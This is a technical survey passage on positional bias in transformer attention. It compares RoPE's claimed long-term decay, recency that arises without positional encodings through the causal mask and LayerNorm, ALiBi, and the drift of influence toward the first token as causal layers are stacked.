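When RoPE uses all pairs equally, each tenfold increase in distance lowers the score by about a quarter of its value at distance zero, until the distance approaches the base. The decay is logarithmic, as in the ALiBi variant that Schröder and colleagues tested, with a slope of about 0.62 in this example. That slope is too small for recent tokens to keep a fixed share of the weight as the text grows. Choosing different pairs would not change this in the long run, because rotation leaves the lengths of queries and keys unchanged. RoPE scores therefore stay within a fixed range at any distance, and in a long enough text the weights disperse as they do without an encoding.

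### The mathematical case for decay

Su and colleagues supported the claim that RoPE decays with distance in two ways. They plotted the score for queries and keys whose entries are all ones, which is the aligned case, and they proved an upper bound. *CoMemo* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, sets out the derivation of the bound step by step: the *CoMemo* appendix first treats each pair as a complex number, so that the product of query pair and key pair is a number $h_l$ with size $|q_l||k_l|$ and the content angle as its angle. Rotation multiplies $h_l$ by a factor $e^{\mathrm{i} d \theta_l}$ that depends only on distance. Let $S_l$ be the sum of the first $l$ of these factors. Each factor is the difference between two neighbouring sums, and regrouping the terms moves the differences onto the $h_l$. The result is

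$$\Bigl|\sum_l h_l\, e^{\mathrm{i} d \theta_l}\Bigr| \le \max_l |h_{l+1} - h_l| \cdot \sum_l |S_l|,$$

with $h$ set to zero after the last pair. The second factor on the right shrinks on average as distance grows, because the rotation factors point in more and more different directions and cancel.

Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *ID-Align* that this inequality is not tight. With 128 pairs and every $h_l$ equal to 1, the sum on the left can never exceed 128, whatever the rotation, while the right side at distance zero is $1 + 2 + \dots + 128 = 8{,}256$. The right side therefore has to shrink by more than 98% before it excludes anything. The bound also limits only the magnitude of the score. If a poorly matching key has a strongly negative score, a shrinking bound pushes that score up toward zero, and the token gains weight as it gets farther away.

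Papers nonetheless routinely describe RoPE as having long-term decay. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), another paper on models that combine images and text, presents this decay as a direct result of how RoPE sets its rotation speeds.

Wu and colleagues prove a version of the claim for attention weights. They consider a head with only two dimensions, which means one pair with a slow rotation speed $\theta$, and assume that the content angle is at most $\delta\theta$ for every query and key. They also need $(\delta + N - 1)\theta \le \pi$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, so that the content angle and the rotation together stay within half a turn. For $\theta$ = 1/10,000 this permits texts of up to about 31,000 tokens. Under these conditions there are positive constants for which

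$$C_{\min}\, e^{-c\, d^2 \theta^2} \le A_{ij} \le C_{\max}\, e^{-c'\, d^2 \theta^2}.$$

The exponent contains the square of the distance because a cosine is approximately a parabola near its peak. Wu and colleagues note that the decay is much weaker than ALiBi's because $\theta$ is small, and the table above also shows this weaker decay.

The inequality is also weaker than its ALiBi counterpart because ALiBi's $md$ grows without limit, while $d\theta$ can't exceed $\pi$ under the lemma's conditions. The two exponential factors therefore stay within fixed limits, and with suitable constants the inequality holds even for a row in which every token has the same weight. The decay comes from the assumption of small content angles, which already puts the head close to the aligned case.

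Wu and colleagues also prove a version for heads with more dimensions. It assumes that each pair of dimensions contributes a fixed share of the query's and key's length, and that even the fastest pair rotates at most half a turn over the whole text. If that pair rotates one radian per token, the text can have at most four tokens. The result is useful only if the model barely uses its fast pairs, and Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly true of large models.

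### Do queries and keys line up in trained models?

In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) make the main case against decay. They object that the usual argument starts with vectors that already point the same way, which is rare in practice. They prove that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected score is zero at every distance, because rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution. In their simulation, the score decayed for all-ones vectors but not for random vectors. Repeating a single random query and a single random key at every position also gave no clear decay.

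Li and Zhang answer that mean zero is a strong assumption. If queries and keys have mean vectors $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$, with independent noise around them, the expected score is $\mu_q^\top R\, \mu_k$, where $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Depending on the two means, this score can fall with distance, rise, or vary in a more complicated way, so whether RoPE decays on average has to be measured in trained models.

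They tested it on sentences from WikiText. In each layer of a language model, they randomly picked query and key vectors from before the RoPE rotation. They kept each pair fixed, increased only the relative position from zero, and recorded the average dot product, which fell as distance increased. This applies the fixed-content comparison from the single-row proof to scores. It shows that the rotation lowers the average score of distant tokens, which implies that queries and keys line up to some extent on average. Because the average covers many heads and pairs, some heads could still peak far from the query. The average also doesn't determine the attention weights, which depend more on the highest scores in a row than on the average score.

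Li and Zhang also give a practical example of the decay's effect. Some models that process images encode each picture twice, as a small thumbnail and at high resolution, which can multiply the number of image tokens by five and push matching parts of the two versions far apart. When Li and Zhang gave each high-resolution token the same position number as the matching thumbnail token, performance on one set of relation-reasoning questions improved by 6.09%. They trained the models with the new numbering, so the improvement may not come only from the change in distance.

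Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, measured attention scores in text without moving tokens. They define an encoding's "intrinsic distance bias" as the average score at a given distance, taken over content and multiplied by a constant. Any dependence on distance that remains after averaging can't come from one particular query or key. They drew 10,000 pairs of scores from a model with RoPE reading old books. One score in each pair came from a token 0 to 100 places back, the other from a token 10,000 to 10,100 places back. The nearer token scored higher by 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In a model they trained with their own encoding, the average difference was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

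If two tokens would otherwise have equal scores, adding 4.1 to one gives it about 60 times the attention weight of the other. If the most recent 101 tokens in a text of 10,000 all scored 4.1 higher than the rest, they would hold 38% of the attention instead of 1%. That is a large recency bias, but older tokens would still hold most of the attention.

Part of the gap in this comparison may come from content the model learned to match, since nearby words are often related. The vectors also adapted to RoPE during training. The alternative encoding isn't a NoPE baseline, because it multiplies each content score by a cosine whose angle depends on distance and on a second dot product between query and key. Scores at long distances are therefore positive about as often as negative, and their average is close to zero by design.

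Wang and colleagues also prove that RoPE favours near tokens over very distant ones, assuming, in effect, that queries and keys are positively aligned on average. They checked this assumption in layer 15 of their 7-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 pairs of positions up to 65,536 tokens apart, and their measure of alignment never fell below about 1.07. The finding agrees with Li and Zhang's. But the theorem is far from covering such a model, because with the limits measured there, the proof needs a base with about 1,300 digits, and the model's base was 500,000. A proof's constants are often much worse than necessary, but the measurements are better evidence here.

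Even with positive alignment, the decay eventually ends. Wang and colleagues prove that at extreme distances the average score keeps swinging between positive and negative values, because the slow pairs complete full rotations and at some distances nearly all of them point the same way. Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, found that RoPE fails to keep its decay in texts longer than those in training. Their experiments suggest that many content angles are obtuse, and the formula for a single pair shows how this could break the decay. For a slow pair with $\theta$ = 1/10,000 and a content angle of 100 degrees, the contribution is negative at distance zero and rises steadily to a peak about 17,500 tokens back.

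### Fast pairs, slow pairs and previous-token heads

Averaging over heads hides how single heads use the rotation. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance $r$, some key scores highest when it is exactly $r$ places back. They set the content angle of every pair to $r\theta_l$, so the rotation cancels all the angles at distance $r$. Setting $r = 1$ gives a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the query whatever it contains, and $r = 0$ gives a diagonal head, in which each token attends to itself.

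A sharp attention pattern needs more than one pair of dimensions. If only the fastest-rotating pair contributed, the token seven places back would reach 96% of the top score, because it is six radians from the chosen token, nearly a full turn. The token 45 places back would reach 99.98%. Pairs that rotate at other speeds break these near-ties, and queries and keys with larger norms widen the remaining gaps until the chosen token has almost all the weight.

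Barbero and colleagues found both previous-token and diagonal heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys across ten quotations from Shakespeare, since short pairs can hardly affect the score. The slow pairs were much longer than the rest in most heads, but the previous-token and diagonal heads relied mainly on the fastest pairs. The slow pairs were also longer in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with a base of 500,000.

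In a head that relies on slow pairs, RoPE changes the scores little over a few thousand tokens. The table above gives a loss of only 0.03 at 1,000 tokens, even with perfect alignment. RoPE has a strong effect in the few heads that rely on fast pairs, but it selects a particular distance, which is zero or one in the heads Barbero and colleagues describe. One head in Gemma combines the two. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. Barbero and colleagues attribute the first behaviour to fast pairs and the second to slow ones. For most queries, this head's weights favour the earliest token in the text.

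RoPE and no encoding (NoPE) also differ in whether a single head can attend to just the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single NoPE head can produce neither a previous-token nor a diagonal pattern. Their counterexample is a three-token text made up of a special token followed by two copies of the same word. The two copies have the same key, so the last query must give them equal weight, and neither can receive more than half. In the first layer of a NoPE model, copies of the same word therefore always get equal weight wherever they appear, so a head there has no recency bias between tokens with the same content.

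The proof applies to one attention head in isolation, as Barbero and colleagues stress, so it doesn't conflict with Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof that a deeper NoPE network can in principle represent distance.

ALiBi can't build these patterns in the first layer either, because it always favours the more recent of two identical tokens, and by a fixed factor. When a word appears twice in a row, the query's own token outweighs the previous one, so a previous-token head is impossible. The factor for adjacent copies is $e^m$, about 1.65 for a slope of 1/2, so the query's own token gets at most 62% of the weight once there are two copies. A RoPE head, by contrast, can concentrate on one recent token or on one much farther back.

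If the slow pairs' gradual decay were what makes RoPE useful, removing it should harm the model. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, with some of the slowest pairs left unrotated. On Wikipedia text, with a context of 8,000 tokens, the perplexities were:

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All | 4.463 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 |
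| Fastest quarter | 4.530 |
| None | 4.859 |

In the aligned case with all pairs in equal use, leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated stops the decay after about 1,000 tokens, at a quarter of the original score rather than near zero. The model performed no worse with this change, and on a second dataset the two versions were practically tied. Rotating only the fastest quarter gave most of the improvement that full rotation gives over no rotation, so the models benefited mainly from the pairs that distinguish nearby positions. Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test longer contexts, where the slowest pairs turn far enough to matter more.

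### Attention on a repeated word

Fu and colleagues instead removed content from the comparison by feeding trained models a text that repeats one word ("the the the ..."). In a model whose encoding acts only on attention scores, every token then starts with the same vector. Each layer averages identical values, so the vectors stay identical at every depth, whatever the attention weights. Because all keys have the same content, only the encoding can make a query's weights differ. In a NoPE model, the token at position $i$ would give each of the first $i$ tokens a weight of exactly $1/i$.

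Fu and colleagues plotted the attention weights of five models on this input and on ordinary text. On this input, Llama 2, which uses RoPE, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, showed an even pattern that decayed with distance. They lost the attention sink, the large weight on the first token that appears in ordinary text. GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings, kept its sink even though every word was the same. Its absolute encoding is enough to distinguish the first position and produces a primacy bias when content is equal.

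OpenAI's GPT-OSS also kept its attention sink, although it uses RoPE. Fu and colleagues attribute this to learned numbers that the model adds to the softmax denominator, which act like an extra token that can absorb attention.

For Llama 2, the test adds to the evidence from Li and Zhang. When a word attends to a copy of itself, the content angles in a trained RoPE model are close enough to alignment that the score falls with distance. But the result covers one special input, and Fu and colleagues report it as heat maps without a measured rate of decay. The angles may also be closer to alignment for a word and its copy than for two different words.

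## Recency that arises without any encoding

A model trained without positional encodings (NoPE) spreads its attention evenly over a text that repeats one word. When the tokens differ, as in ordinary text, the causal mask alone makes the vectors of neighbouring tokens similar. A NoPE model can use this similarity to favour recent tokens, so it isn't a neutral baseline for measuring what an encoding adds.

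### Averages over almost the same tokens

Suppose a first-layer head in a model without positional encodings gives every visible token equal weight. Its output at position 5 is the average of the first five value vectors, and its output at position 4 is the average of the first four, so the two averages share four vectors. The output at position 1 is the first value vector, which makes up only a fifth of the average at position 5.

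To put a number on the resemblance, assume that the value vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to one another, as long random vectors nearly are. The output $y_i$, an average of $i$ such vectors, then has length $1/\sqrt{i}$, and its dot product with an earlier output $y_j$ is $1/i$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is

$$\cos(y_i, y_j) = \frac{1/i}{(1/\sqrt{i})(1/\sqrt{j})} = \sqrt{\frac{j}{i}}.$$

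The similarity between the output at position 5 and earlier outputs rises from 0.45 at position 1 to 0.63, 0.77 and 0.89 at positions 2, 3 and 4.

An untrained model's attention weights are nearly equal. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues analysed a causal NoPE model with 768 dimensions, 12 heads and parameters randomly initialised with the usual standard deviation, $\sigma = 0.02$. Its attention scores have a variance of about 0.0079, so a score one standard deviation above the average gets only about 9% more weight than an average score.

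Chi and colleagues studied how the length of the average changes with position. Averaging more unrelated vectors gives a shorter result, and in a model of width $D$ each coordinate of the attention output at position $i$ has variance $D^2\sigma^4/i$. In the model they simulated, the variance is 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00018 at position 512. A bidirectional model lacks this positional signal because every token averages over the whole text, so all the variances are equal.

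The signal survives layer normalization, which rescales every vector to a standard size, because the residual connection has already mixed the average with the token's own embedding, whose variance doesn't depend on position. Normalization rescales the whole vector, so it preserves the balance between the two. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of a single coordinate still changes with position after normalization, unless the random weights feeding that coordinate have exactly the average strength.

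Chi and colleagues also checked a NoPE model trained on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly even and the variance fell with position, much as in the untrained model. Higher layers did not fit the theory, and the researchers suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position.

Shrinking variance indicates a token's position, but it doesn't by itself make a query prefer recent tokens. If anything, it singles out the first token, which averages over only itself and so has the largest variance. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, attribute the attention sink to this difference in variance. They argue that the sink is a by-product of the architecture and that simple changes to it can adjust the sink's strength.

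### Similarity in small models, before and after training

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed that NoPE models could find positions from the similarity between vectors instead. They trained six-layer causal models with 10.6 million parameters and no encoding on four synthetic tasks:

- adding numbers of up to three digits
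- reversing a string of up to 16 digits
- finding where a digit first occurs in a sequence
- working out how a sequence has been reordered

Each task had 20,000 training examples, and training was repeated with five random seeds. All inputs were short, at 22 tokens or fewer.

Their adjacency probability score compares a token's vector with those of the tokens up to its position. The score is the share of pairs of those tokens in which the nearer one has the more similar vector, and random vectors score about 0.5. The table gives average scores for the vectors entering the first layer and those leaving several later layers.

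| Model | Token embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, range over the four tasks | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Trained on addition | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Trained on reversal | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Trained on indexing | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Trained on ordering | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

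A single layer of causal attention produces the pattern even before training. Training weakens it, mostly in the upper layers. Zuo and colleagues think the model may need position mainly in its early layers, which leaves the later ones free for other information. The pattern also appeared in models with 12 and 24 layers and in narrower and wider ones, but not in a bidirectional model.

Large starting weights destroy this effect. When the weights started with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the scores after the first layer ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. The formula Chi and colleagues derived for the variance of the attention scores suggests why. In the model they simulated, weights ten times larger raise the standard deviation of those scores from about 0.09 to 8.9. A few tokens then receive nearly all the attention in each row, so neighbouring positions no longer average over the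 same tokens.

Zuo and colleagues compared similarity and variance as position signals by scoring how well each ordered the tokens. In the last layer of the trained models, variance scored between 0.43 and 0.85, and similarity between 0.76 and 0.85. They also trained probes to predict a token's position from its whole vector, its variance, or its similarity to the last token's vector. In almost every layer, the similarity probe made the smallest errors. None of the probes was perfect, so neither signal fully explains how models without an encoding solve these tasks.

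The adjacency score records which of two tokens is more similar to a given token, but not by how much. It also measures similarity between the vectors passed from layer to layer, and a query does not necessarily give more weight to the keys that resemble it.

### How normalization turns similarity into higher scores

*LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Behind RoPE*, connects the causal mask to attention scores. It defines a layer as having recency bias if, in every row of the attention scores $S$, each visible token scores higher than every earlier token, that is, $S_{ij} > S_{ik}$ whenever $i \ge j > k$. Attention weights then also rise with position, which shifts weight toward later tokens compared with a uniform row.

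The analysis uses a model with no learned parameters. Each layer normalizes its input and uses the result as query, key and value, with one head, a causal mask and no feed-forward network. The inputs are independent random vectors, so they contain no language or order. Any bias in the scores must therefore come from the architecture.

Normalization gives every vector length $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the width of the model. A token's score for itself in the first layer is therefore $\sqrt{D}$, and its score for any other token is close to zero by comparison. After softmax, a token at position $i$ gives itself $e^{\sqrt D}$ times as much weight as it gives each earlier token, so with $y_k$ now standing for the normalized input at position $k$, its output is

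$$x_i = \frac{e^{\sqrt{D}}\, y_i + \sum_{k<i} y_k}{e^{\sqrt{D}} + i - 1}.$$

The second layer normalizes these outputs and takes their dot products. For $i > j$, Kim and colleagues obtain the score

$$S^{(2)}_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{D}\,\bigl(e^{\sqrt{D}} + j - 1\bigr)}{\sqrt{e^{2\sqrt{D}} + i - 1}\;\sqrt{e^{2\sqrt{D}} + j - 1}}.$$

Within a row, $i$ is fixed and the expression increases with $j$, which is their Theorem 1. A later key averages over more of the tokens that the query also averages over, so the two vectors have more in common.

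Their Proposition 1 states that the bias vanishes from the second layer without normalization. In the formula for unnormalized vectors, the key's position cancels out, so every earlier token gets the same score. The case of equal weights shows why. A dot product is the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity grows in proportion to $\sqrt{j}$, as Zuo and colleagues' explanation suggests, while the key's length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{j}$, as Chi and colleagues found, so the two effects cancel exactly. Normalization removes the difference in length, so only the effect of similarity remains.

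The effect in the theorem is very small. For a model of width 16 and a query at position 10, the formula gives scores of 0.073 for token 1 and 0.084 for token 9, a difference of about 1% in attention weight. Over the same eight steps, an ALiBi head with slope 1/256 creates a difference of about 3%.

To see how often the bias shows up in individual rows, Kim and colleagues simulated the model ten million times on ten random vectors. They report a recency probability, the chance that the nearer of two earlier tokens has the higher score, leaving out the query's own token. In the first layer, this probability was 0.5 in every setting, which means there was no bias.

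| Setting | Width 16, layer 2 | Width 16, layer 4 | Width 64, layer 2 | Width 64, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization, unrelated inputs | 0.5005 | 0.0140 | 0.5000 | 0.0001 |
| Normalization, unrelated inputs | 0.5015 | 0.5114 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Normalization, correlated inputs | 0.6382 | 0.9079 | 0.5544 | 0.7073 |
| Normalization, correlated inputs, residual connection | 0.5931 | 0.7078 | 0.5457 | 0.6053 |

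With unrelated inputs, normalization barely moves the probability away from 0.5. The bias becomes clear when the inputs are correlated, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between any two of them. This setting is closer to trained language models, whose token embeddings tend to point in similar directions. Adding the residual connection weakens the bias, because each token then keeps more of its own vector, which it doesn't share with its neighbours. Kim and colleagues prove that the bias in the second layer remains after both changes.

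The top row develops a strong primacy bias by the fourth layer, where the earlier token almost always has the higher score. This agrees with Wu and colleagues, who found that stacked causal masks favour earlier positions.

### Model width and learned matrices

The bias in the simulation also fades as models get wider, because the first layer mixes tokens less. At width 1,024, the recency probability in the second layer is 0.5000 even with correlated inputs. If every pair of inputs has similarity $\alpha$, a token in a model of width $D$ gives each earlier token $e^{-(1-\alpha)\sqrt{D}}$ times the weight it gives itself. For unrelated inputs, that is 1/55 at width 16 and about 1/3,000 at width 64. A similarity of 0.5 raises these fractions to about 1/7 and 1/55. At width 1,024, the fraction is about one ten-millionth even with correlated inputs, so each token attends almost entirely to itself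 and its output shares almost nothing with its neighbours' outputs.

This is weak evidence about wide models in practice, where learned matrices set the size of the scores. The untrained model in Chi and colleagues' analysis has 768 dimensions, yet its attention weights are nearly even and it mixes tokens thoroughly. In *Behind RoPE*, the 2025 version of the paper, Kim and colleagues found that dividing the scores by $D$ instead of $\sqrt{D}$ restored the pattern. A token's score for itself is then 1, so $e$ replaces $e^{\sqrt{D}}$ in the formula and the factor $\sqrt{D}$ in front disappears. For a query at position 10 and unrelated inputs, the second-layer score rises from 0.25 for token 1 to 0.67 for token 9, which gives token 9 about one and a half times the weight of token 1.

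A more serious gap between the theorem and a real model is that the theorem uses the same vector as query and key, so similar vectors always score highly, whereas real heads have separate query and key matrices. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) work out when similarity between vectors carries over to attention scores. The average score at a given distance depends on how well the product of a head's query and key matrices aligns with the similarity between vectors at that distance. Random matrices have no such alignment on average, so an untrained NoPE model has recency in its vectors but, on average, none in its scores. Training can then align the matrices so that similar vectors score higher, or do the reverse, in which case the head prefers distant tokens.

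*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) shows why this alignment takes time. Token embeddings start out small and therefore close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a NoPE model the vectors then stay close through all the layers, with high probability over the random starting weights, so attention stays close to the even weight $1/i$. They define positional bias as any fixed pattern of preference over positions, such as attending to the previous token, and show that the spread of the embeddings limits both the bias and its gradient. These limits don't depend on the length of the text.

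Gelberg and colleagues also measured the gradients at the start of training for two patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. For both patterns, the gradients were far smaller in the NoPE model than in a model with RoPE, and the gap widened in deeper layers. In their extreme case, a text that repeats one word, the query and key matrices receive no gradient, so the model can't learn any preference for position from such a text.

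These results fit the high adjacency scores that Zuo and colleagues found in untrained models. Vectors can be almost perfectly ordered by similarity while the differences between them are too small to affect the attention weights, so the model has to learn to use that order.

There is some evidence that models learn this. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim and colleagues trained a NoPE language model with 1.5 billion parameters and followed it step by step from the first layer to the second. After the first layer's attention, residual connection and normalization, the similarities rose with the position of the key, as in the theory. The feed-forward network reversed the pattern and the next normalization restored it, but Kim and colleagues could not explain either change. In the second layer, the scores rose steadily toward recent tokens. These results are averages over many texts from one model, and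 Kim and colleagues caution that the patterns depend strongly on the learned parameters.

### Absolute position and the length of the text

Unlike ALiBi's, the recency bias that comes from the mask doesn't depend on distance alone. Kim and colleagues derive a second-layer score that is the product of two factors, one set by the query's position and the other by the key's. Two tokens ten places apart therefore get a different score at the start of a text than in the middle. Kim and colleagues expect this unevenness to hurt models on texts longer than those in training.

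The case of equal weights shows how large the difference is. Dawes and colleagues number tokens from zero and write the similarity between outputs $d$ places apart as approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{i - d + 1}{i + 1}},$$

which is the earlier $\sqrt{j/i}$ in different notation. For $i = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, one output averages 1,001 values and the other 991 of the same values. They share 99% of their terms, and their similarity is 0.995. The token right before the query has a similarity of 0.9995. A head would have to tell these two numbers apart to prefer the nearer token.

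The next table does the same for other query positions, now counting tokens from 1.

| Query position | Similarity, 1 token back | Similarity, 10 tokens back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.707 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9950 | 0.0045 |
| 8,000 | 0.99994 | 0.99937 | 0.0006 |

The signal is strongest in short inputs like those Zuo and colleagues used, because the difference over a fixed distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Chi and colleagues saw a similar problem with variance, which changes so little at late positions that a model may struggle to locate tokens there.

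Dawes and colleagues tested the prediction on untrained models by measuring the similarity between outputs of the first attention layer at distances of up to 4,096 tokens in a text of about 8,000 tokens. In the NoPE model, the outputs became so similar as the text went on that most distances were indistinguishable. A layer that averages over a fixed number of recent tokens avoids this, because the overlap between two of its averages depends on how far apart they are and not on the length of the text.

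The similarity $\sqrt{j/i}$ depends only on the ratio of the two positions, so a token halfway back has a similarity of 0.71 with the query whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. As the text grows, the similarity still separates the recent half from the older half, but it differs less and less among the last few tokens.

The effect on attention weights is easiest to compare with the earlier figures for the last ten tokens. The comparison assumes that a later head's score is eight times the similarity, the scale in Kim and colleagues' model at width 64, and that the similarities follow $\sqrt{j/i}$.

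| Text length | Even attention | NoPE with this bias | ALiBi, slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10% | 37% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.1% | 0.46% | 3.8% |

On a short text, the NoPE head favours recent tokens much more than the shallow ALiBi head does. At 10,000 tokens, the ALiBi head gives the last ten tokens about eight times as much weight as the NoPE head does. The NoPE head's weights spread out as the text grows because the similarity can never exceed 1. A comparison of trained models on short inputs could therefore find similar recency bias in ALiBi and NoPE, or a stronger bias in NoPE, but this would be weak evidence about long inputs.

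Correlated inputs strengthen the recency bias in the ten-token simulation, but they make it flatten sooner on long texts. If any two value vectors have a similarity of 0.5 and the weights are equal, a query at position 1,000 has a similarity of 0.71 with token 1, 0.95 with token 10 and 0.996 with token 100. Its similarity with every later token is between 0.996 and 1. Scores that follow these similarities would still count as recency-biased under Kim and colleagues' definition, since they never stop rising. In practice, they would be lower for the first few tokens and almost equal for the rest of the text.

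### Traces of the mask in models with RoPE

Models with a positional encoding still have a causal mask, so the effects of the two might combine. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim and colleagues first added RoPE to a parameter-free simulation. With random inputs, the attention scores showed no pattern in the first layer but varied with distance from the second layer on. The scores for the earliest keys also differed from what distance alone would give, and this difference disappeared when they removed the mask.

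They then looked for the same departure in three trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They averaged the scores, then subtracted the mean of all scores at the same distance to remove any effect of distance alone. From the second layer on, a pattern remained in all three models. Its size was about 1, compared with typical scores of up to about 10, and it emphasised the first few keys. If the mask does cause this pattern, it pulls attention away from recent tokens in these models. The attention sink occurs at the same position and could account for part of the pattern.

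The published version omits this analysis and lists the interaction between RoPE and the mask as not yet examined, so the result is best treated as preliminary. Ruscio and colleagues provide separate evidence that the mask leaves absolute-position patterns in models with RoPE. The patterns were strongest for the first five query positions, fell to about a quarter of that size over the next seven, halved again by position 25, and were small after that. Among the first five queries, the mask accounted for 80% of the effect in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in Mistral 7B. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rest to position information that earlier layers had written into the tokens' vectors.

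## What happens when layers are stacked

Within one layer, a recency-favouring term shifts attention weight toward later tokens. With more layers, that shift alone does not determine which tokens have the most influence, because after the first layer every position holds a mixture of earlier tokens, and attention to a recent position can bring in information from old ones. Stacking causal layers shifts cumulative influence toward the start of the text, and an encoding such as ALiBi counteracts this.

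### Routes through two layers

Leave residual connections aside for now. In the top layer, the token at position $i$ takes a share $A^{(2)}_{ik}$ of the vector at position $k$. That vector is itself a mixture, in which input token $j$ has the share $A^{(1)}_{kj}$. Multiplying the shares along each route and adding up the routes gives

$$P_{ij} = \sum_{k=j}^{i} A^{(2)}_{ik}\, A^{(1)}_{kj}.$$

This is the matrix product $P = A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$. With $T$ layers, $P = A^{(T)} \cdots A^{(1)}$, and each row still sums to 1.

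In this example, a two-layer causal model has no positional encoding and three tokens have equal content scores. Token 3 can reach token 1 by three routes: directly in the top layer (1/3), through token 2 (1/3 × 1/2), or through its own position (1/3 × 1/3). These weights add up to 0.611. The two routes to token 2 add up to 0.278, and the single route from token 3 to itself has a weight of 0.111. Although both layers spread attention evenly, the first token has 5.5 times as much influence as the last.

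With ALiBi at a slope of $\ln 2$, token 3 attends to the three tokens with weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and token 2 attends to the first two with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. After two layers, the three tokens' influences on the last token are 0.320, 0.354 and 0.327. The penalty nearly halves the first token's influence and nearly triples the last token's. Even so, the two influences are almost equal after two layers, although token 3 gives itself four times as much weight as the first token within each layer. The table continues the calculation to ten layers.

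| Layers | NoPE, token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | ALiBi, token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.727 | 0.212 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.955 | 0.041 | 0.004 |

At every depth, ALiBi leaves less influence with the early tokens than NoPE does. It delays the drift toward token 1 without stopping it.

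### Why the first token wins in the limit

Wu and colleagues prove that this drift happens for any text. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a causal network without encodings, residual connections or feed-forward layers. As the number of layers grows, the first token's influence on every token tends to 1. For every later token $j$, after $t+1$ layers,

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The theorem requires the query and key matrices, and the accumulated product of the value matrices, to stay within fixed limits at every depth. The content scores then stay within a fixed range, so softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least $\epsilon$. Consider the influence that lies at position $j$ or later. In each layer, at least $\epsilon$ of it moves to each of the $j-1$ earlier positions, and the mask prevents it from coming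 back.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes the same asymmetry as a property of a graph. Every token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The last token can gather information from earlier tokens only once per layer, and there is no later token to carry its information further. The proof needs softmax to give every visible token some weight, a property that Lee also stresses. With α-entmax, a head can give each token full weight on itself, and if all heads do this in every layer, no information moves between tokens at any depth.

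The theorem guarantees only a slow collapse. Suppose the scores in each row have a spread of 5.69, the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in the smaller Gemma model. In a text of 1,000 tokens, softmax then gives each token a weight of at least about 3 in a million. After 32 layers, this ensures only that the last token's influence on itself has fallen to 90% or less. The collapse is much faster when attention is spread evenly across tokens, as in the three-token example, but the theorem doesn't show that trained models collapse that fast.

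Hiding the distant tokens doesn't prevent the collapse either. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Influence still converges on the first token of the whole text, at a rate that depends on the ratio of text length to window size. With a window of two tokens, information moves at most one position per layer, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the first token can't influence the last until layer 999. The same applies to an ALiBi head whose distant weights round to zero, since it behaves like a window.

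### ALiBi's influence can peak far from the query

For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues derive the shape of the profile. In their Theorem 4.5, the influence of a token $d$ places back after $t+1$ layers is

$$P_{ij} = \Theta\!\left(\binom{t+d}{d}\, e^{-md}\right),$$

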